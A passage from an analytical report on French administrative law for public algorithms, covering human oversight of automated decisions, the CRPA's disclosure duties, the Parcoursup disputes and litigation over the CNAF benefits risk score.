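The CNCDH also recommends that staff who depart from the algorithm's result should face no additional formalities, which follows from Maxwell's point about blame. The Conseil d'État is less strict and leaves each administration to decide when officials may depart from a recommendation. Where software would block an unusual case, the Conseil favours a warning that the official can override, with a record of each override. These records would help to find faults in the system. But if an administration records only overrides, it draws attention to the officials who use their own judgement. Also checking a random sample of cases where officials accepted the result would be fairer and would reveal more about automation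 bias.

The Défenseur wants binding criteria, whereas the Conseil d'État asked for guidance. Before using a system, an administration would have to define when the official intervenes, what the official must check and what other information to consider. The administration would also allocate time and staff, and could test whether the intervention catches errors. The official could, for example, do the same task as the algorithm and choose between the two answers if they differ. This would be a real safeguard, but it would cancel most of the savings that led the administration to automate.

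The AI Act may fill part of this gap. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee high-risk systems can understand their limits, watch for automation bias and override the result. But a points-based procedure like Affelnet probably falls outside the Act. The Défenseur also worries about a filter in the Act that can remove a system from the high-risk category, for example if the system only performs a preparatory task. The filter does not apply to systems that profile people.

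### The direct applicability test

If nobody can agree on criteria for human intervention, the Défenseur suggests looking instead at the algorithm's result, using a test devised by the legal scholar Liane Huttner. A result is "directly applicable" if it can supply the substance of a decision on its own. It must be clear enough to need no interpretation, precise enough to apply to the case, and complete enough to leave no room for discretion. The rules on fully automated decisions would then apply automatically.

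Affelnet seems to meet all three criteria. Its result assigns a pupil to a particular lycée or to none of those requested, and it can take effect without anyone interpreting it or adding to it. Huttner's test is whether the result could serve as the decision without the académie's commission, so it would not matter if the académie objected that the commission is free to change the result. Under this test, the Défenseur would not have needed to find out what the commission did in 2021.

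The test is useful because an administration can apply it before launch, and an outsider can apply it without knowing what happened in the office. It classifies each use of an algorithm separately, so the same program could count as decision-making in one procedure and as decision support in another. In disability compensation, for example, a calculated amount is not the whole decision if professionals still have to assess what help the person needs.

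The test creates a serious problem where sensitive data are involved. Fully automated decisions cannot rest on such data, and health data, especially about disability, are common in social services. Suppose that a school allocation system gives priority to disabled pupils and produces a complete result. Under the test, using their health data would be unlawful even if an official carefully checked every file. The administration would have to drop the priority or redesign the process so that the algorithm no longer produced a complete result. A rule meant to prevent discrimination could therefore harm disabled people.

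The Défenseur recognises the difficulty and asks the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, for clear guidelines on what counts as sensitive data. It also wants a discussion of whether the ban is a suitable response to the risk of discrimination. That discussion should come before the test, because European courts have been reading "sensitive data" broadly, to include information that reveals a sensitive trait indirectly.

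Another weakness of Huttner's test is that it might not cover risk scores. A score that leads a benefits office to inspect someone is not a complete decision about that person's benefits. The Court of Justice examines how heavily the final decision relies on the score, which suits such cases better. Huttner's test works best for allocations and calculations.

### Later developments

The government does not appear to have adopted either of the Défenseur's proposals. However, on 26 October 2026, after protests by pupils, ministers committed to replacing Parcoursup (Ministère de l'Education nationale, *Remplacement de la plateforme Parcoursup, plafonnement du nombre d’élèves par classe*, 2026). *Les lycéens ont gagné* (Boero, 2026) reports that the new system is due for the 2028 admissions round and that candidates should get clear explanations of refusals in 2027. In early November the political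 groups in the Sénat were still debating what should replace the platform (Mollier-Sabet, *Suppression de Parcoursup, et après*, 2026).

Explaining refusals would be progress, but software can generate an explanation for a file that nobody has read. In his November report, Buffet reiterated that the institution had regularly found too little human involvement in examining individual files, according to LCP. Replacing Parcoursup gives the government an opportunity to specify what admissions boards must do and to give them enough time to do it.

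Regulators have gone further against a private company. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, in cooperation with the CNIL, fined Uber €824.99 million for taking automated individual decisions about its drivers, according to the CNIL's *Décisions automatisées*. The case began with a 2020 complaint by the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights association, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. They objected, among other things, to automated decisions that cut them off from the platform temporarily or permanently. The CNIL could not fine an académie for a similar failure, because French law exempts processing by the state from its fines. A family's main remedies are still to appeal, complain to the Défenseur or go to court, but it must first suspect that something went wrong.

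## What must an administration reveal about its algorithms?

The parents in the Affelnet case discovered the error by asking for information. A 2016 law, the *loi pour une République numérique*, added rights to the CRPA for requests like theirs. Administrations must tell people when they use an algorithm to make decisions about them, explain on request how it worked, and publish the rules of their main algorithms. Anyone can also ask for the source code.

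### The duties in the CRPA

An individual decision that relies on an algorithm must carry an explicit notice (*mention explicite*) that the administration used an algorithm and that the person or organisation concerned can request more information. The duty also covers algorithms applied without a computer, since a paper scoring grid can count as an algorithm, according to Etalab's *Les algorithmes publics*.

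If the person asks for more, the administration owes four things, in a form the person can understand:

- how the algorithm contributed to the decision, and how much;
- the data it processed and where they came from;
- the parameters and, where relevant, their weights, as applied to the person's case;
- the operations the algorithm carried out.

The second item would have revealed the missing marks in the Affelnet case. But the parents' request did not mention the relevant articles of the CRPA, and the Défenseur des droits notes that officials can have trouble recognising such requests. It wants administrations to train their staff and the government to publish template letters.

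Public bodies with more than 50 full-time equivalent staff must publish online, for anyone to read, the rules of the main algorithms they use for individual decisions. Local authorities with 3,500 inhabitants or fewer are exempt. Associations and researchers could use these rules to compare, for example, how different regions make the same kind of decision.

Source code is an administrative document under the CRPA. If an administration refuses to release it, or does not reply within a month, the applicant can go to Cada and then to an administrative court. A supplier's intellectual property can block release, but is less of an obstacle than before. According to *Intelligence artificielle et action publique*, since 2021 the standard terms for public IT contracts have given the buyer access to code written specifically for it and allowed it to release that code under an open licence.

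The Conseil d'État adds that access to code is often a guarantee only in theory, because most people cannot read it. Individual claimants who cannot read code can still benefit when a specialist association reads it for them.

### Secrecy, and the one breach that voids a decision

The CRPA exempts algorithms covered by certain secrets, including those protecting national defence, public security, the security of IT systems, and the investigation and prevention of offences. Etalab's guide contains a quiz on eight real systems, six of which are subject to the transparency duties. One exception is a tool that suggests employers to jobseekers, which makes no decisions about anyone. The other is the tax authority's system for targeting fraud checks, which is secret because it helps to detect offences.

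The CNCDH objects that these exceptions were originally meant for access to documents. It accepts that an administration may sometimes have to keep an algorithm's rules secret, but wants no exceptions to the duty to tell people that an algorithm was used. This distinction is sensible, because telling taxpayers that software selected their file lets them know there is something to contest without showing them how to avoid selection next time. The CNCDH also suggests extending the duty to explain to private organisations such as banks, insurers and social networks.

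The Conseil d'État keeps the exceptions to disclosure but wants them interpreted strictly. It says the supervisory authority should have full access to any system whose workings are withheld from the public. It also argues that the tax authority should be able to explain why its software flagged a particular taxpayer, even though a flag is not a decision that the taxpayer can challenge in court.

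Breaking these rules usually has no consequences for an administration. The exception is that, since 1 July 2020, a decision taken solely by automated processing of personal data is void if it lacks the explicit notice. This rule applies to an income tax calculation, but not to a school place if an official played a real part in allocating it. It also does not seem to protect companies and associations, although they too have a right to the notice.

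The rule also depends on recipients noticing that something is missing, which is difficult if they do not know that an algorithm was involved. In December 2020, Forteza (2020), a member of parliament, asked the health ministry in *Transparence des algorithmes publics* why the CNAF, the national family benefits fund, apparently still put no notice on its decisions, for example on the in-work benefit *prime d'activité*. She also asked whether those decisions might be invalid. The question lapsed when the parliamentary term ended in June 2022, apparently without an answer.

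### Etalab's model notice

Etalab's *Fiche pratique : l'obligation de mention explicite* provides a model of the notice required by law, with gaps for the administration to fill in. The notice includes the algorithm's purpose, such as calculating the tax due, and a link to the published rules it follows. It also includes where to ask how those rules applied to the recipient's case. If the administration doesn't reply within a month, the recipient has two months to go to Cada, and the notice explains this too. The notice must be visible online and on the document that announces the decision.

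The guide gives less help with answering requests for more information and publishing an algorithm's rules. In 2024 the Défenseur asked for examples of such answers, guidance and examples on publishing the rules, and a version better suited to local authorities. It also wanted the government to promote the guide better and give more resources to Etalab or a dedicated body. The state's digital directorate had not mentioned the transparency of public algorithms in its 2023 roadmap.

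There was little sign of a response a year later. In November 2025 the page with the model notice still gave its last update as 2 October 2020. The main guide still described the July 2020 rule on void decisions as a future change.

### Can a learned model meet these duties?

The duty to disclose parameters and their weights is easy to meet for a points-based system like Affelnet, because officials set the points. It is harder to meet for models that learn from data. The CNIL defines a parameter as a property learned from the training data, such as the weight of each neuron in a neural network. The legal scholar Winston Maxwell thinks that the exact weighting "will remain a mystery" and that current methods can only approximate it.

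The Défenseur concludes that administrations may not be able to use learning algorithms lawfully for individual decisions, even when an official makes the final decision. It asks the government to determine which systems can meet the CRPA's requirements. Etalab, by contrast, says that administrations may support decisions with machine learning they cannot explain, if a human stays involved. The Défenseur's position is stronger because the duty to disclose weights also applies to partially automated decisions.

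The Défenseur's objection is much stronger against complex models than against simple ones. Engineers can read every number inside a neural network, and an administration could disclose millions of them without helping anyone understand a decision. Engineers often cannot say how much a particular fact, such as the person's income, contributed to the result. A simpler model, such as a logistic regression, gives each characteristic a weight, adds the weights up and converts the total into a probability, so an administration can state exactly how much weight each characteristic has.

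The Conseil d'État does not think perfect explainability should be a condition for using AI, since nobody fully understands how an official's brain works either. It would require more explanation for sensitive systems than for one that counts stray dogs, and would accept a complex model that is harder to explain if it performs well enough. It also says the aim of an explanation is to satisfy the person affected, which is a poor test because people can be satisfied by a wrong explanation.

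The Villani report had already called for research into more explainable models, clearer interfaces and what people need from an explanation. It also argued that auditors could test a system without seeing its code, for instance by submitting large numbers of fictitious profiles. Such tests would show whether the system treats groups differently, but a claimant would still not know why it refused their application.

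The Défenseur therefore wants a right to explanation for every individual decision that an algorithm makes or helps to make. The AI Act contains a similar right, but only for certain decisions that rely on high-risk AI systems. The Défenseur thinks a useful explanation should help people contest the decision. It might include a tool that lets them change an input, such as their age or family income, and see whether the result changes. The Défenseur also distinguishes explaining a result from justifying it. A bank could explain why it refused a loan by telling the applicant, "Your debts would exceed a third of your income." To justify the refusal, it would also have to cite the rule that forbids such loans.

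### The dispute over Parcoursup's ranking criteria

When Parcoursup began in 2018, the law exempted universities' ranking algorithms from the CRPA's disclosure and publication duties to protect the secrecy of admissions boards' deliberations. Rejected applicants could instead ask for the criteria applied to their own file and the educational reasons for the decision.

The Défenseur took decisions on Parcoursup in 2018 and 2019. In January 2019 it recommended that, before applicants made their choices, the ministry publish information on how universities assessed applications, including by algorithm. It argued that this would not breach the secrecy of deliberations, since a board could publish its criteria without revealing its opinion of any individual.

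The student union UNEF tried to obtain the methods and source code that the Université des Antilles used to rank applicants. An administrative court in Guadeloupe ordered the university to hand them over in February 2019. The Conseil d'État overturned that judgment in June, holding that only applicants had a right to this information, and only about their own applications. This ruled out the comparison between groups that is needed to find discrimination.

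UNEF then challenged the law itself. In April 2020 the Conseil constitutionnel recognised a constitutional right of access to administrative documents. It upheld the exemption for Parcoursup, but ruled that once the admissions round is over, each institution must publish the criteria it used and say how far it relied on an algorithm.

UNEF gained a right to general information, but not to the code it had asked for. The Défenseur's recommendation was also only partly met, because a report published after the round comes too late for that year's applicants. They can see general criteria on the platform in advance, but these need not show how a board's algorithm applies them. In November 2026, Buffet was still asking for the criteria of local algorithms to be made public.

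At a parliamentary hearing recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de Mme Soizic Pénicaud* (2026), the MP Philippe Latombe recalled that Cada had favoured publishing the platform's own code, but a court had accepted the administration's refusal because of security flaws. Soizic Pénicaud, co-founder of the Observatoire des algorithmes publics, a volunteer group that tracks government algorithms, replied that the British approach was to repair such flaws rather than withhold the code.

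### The CNAF's risk score

The CNAF scores benefit claimants to help decide whom to check. Its algorithm analyses the data of more than 32 million people and calculates over 13 million scores every month, according to the Syndicat des avocats de France's *Algorithme discriminatoire de notation de la CNAF* (2026). The factors that raise a score include having a low income, being unemployed, and receiving minimum income support or the disabled adults' allowance. The algorithm is a logistic regression, as Pénicaud told the hearing, so the CNAF could disclose its weights, but it chose not to.

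In its 2017 report on welfare fraud, the Défenseur warned that using algorithms to single out categories of claimants for checks could lead to discrimination. Outsiders could not easily test this without seeing the model. In December 2022 Cada advised against releasing the current model, because knowing the variables and their weights might help people commit fraud, but it supported releasing the variables of models no longer in use. La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights association, obtained the code of older versions and published its analysis in 2023.

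Cada's reasoning is more convincing for variables that claimants can change, such as how they fill in forms, than for those they can't, such as disability. According to minutes of the CNAF's ethics committee, published by the CNAF (2025), households that corrected their pre-filled income downwards by €150 in at least two quarterly declarations were 2.9 times as likely to be in the group targeted for checks. Someone committing fraud could use that information, but an honest claimant with a wrong figure on the form would also want to know that correcting it might lead to a check.

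On 15 October 2024, fifteen organisations, including La Quadrature du Net, asked the Conseil d'État to annul the CNAF's refusal to abandon the score. They rely on data protection law and the principle of non-discrimination. The Défenseur has filed submissions in the case, and ten more organisations joined it in January 2026. La Quadrature du Net says in *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) that an internal CNAF study from 2025 recognised the algorithm's discriminatory effects. The association wants the Conseil d'État to refer the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

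The CNAF changed its position on publication while the case was under way. On 15 January 2026 it released the source code of a new model. It presented the model as more transparent in *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026), along with an ethics committee and a charter. Yet five days later it was still defending the secrecy of the current code in court, according to submissions by La Quadrature du Net (2026).

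The new code does not settle the case, because the challenge is to a decision made when the CNAF was using its 2018 model. La Quadrature du Net (2026) requested that model on 28 January. By Cada's earlier reasoning, the CNAF should at least disclose the model's variables, since the CNAF no longer uses it to guide checks.

The CNAF may also have trouble arguing that its officials make the decisions. A working group of its own ethics committee saw a "real risk" that a score would count as an automated decision if it largely determined the outcome, according to minutes published by the CNAF (2025). The ban on using sensitive data could then apply, which would be a particular problem for a score that takes account of a disability benefit.

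The applicants expected a hearing in spring 2026. It is unclear whether the Conseil d'État had ruled by early December.

The Conseil d'État is judging a case on a subject on which it has also advised the government. Its 2022 study listed the profiling of fraudsters among the established uses of public AI, which might worry the applicants. But the study also warned that a system for targeting checks can repeatedly reinforce suspicion of the same categories of people, and it called for secrecy to be interpreted narrowly. Members of the Conseil who advise on a decree cannot judge a challenge to it. This rule does not apply to a general study, so the separation between adviser and judge is less complete here.

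### How many administrations comply?

Nobody seems to know what share of administrations comply with the CRPA. In 2022 the Conseil d'État doubted that the duty to publish rules had much effect. In 2024 the Défenseur reported that some observers thought the duty was not followed in practice, with a few exceptions such as the employment agency France Travail and the departments of Ille-et-Vilaine and Val-d'Oise.

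Pénicaud gave the most recent figures in testimony on 17 March 2026. Seventy volunteers produced the 2025 edition of the Observatoire's inventory. The inventory contained 120 systems, and the volunteers had found budget information for only 14 of them. The Dutch inventory lists 1,384.

The gap shows how much France leaves to unpaid volunteers. It does not mean that France is a tenth as transparent as the Netherlands, because the Observatoire does not claim to have found everything and some of its information comes from sources other than the administrations. Pénicaud also said that the most critical systems were often the least likely to be published. A long inventory does not guarantee good systems, since the Netherlands has recently had another scandal over a predictive algorithm.

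The Défenseur and the Conseil d'État propose different remedies. The Défenseur wants a penalty for failing to publish and a national census of compliance, which would at least produce the missing figures. The Conseil d'État would either clarify which algorithms count as "main" ones or limit the duty to high-risk and other sensitive AI systems, with voluntary publication for the rest. A shorter list might be easier to enforce, but someone would have to decide which systems are sensitive, and an administration that doesn't want to publish has a reason to leave its own systems off the list. The Défenseur's penalty would address that reluctance more directly, provided someone was responsible for checking compliance.
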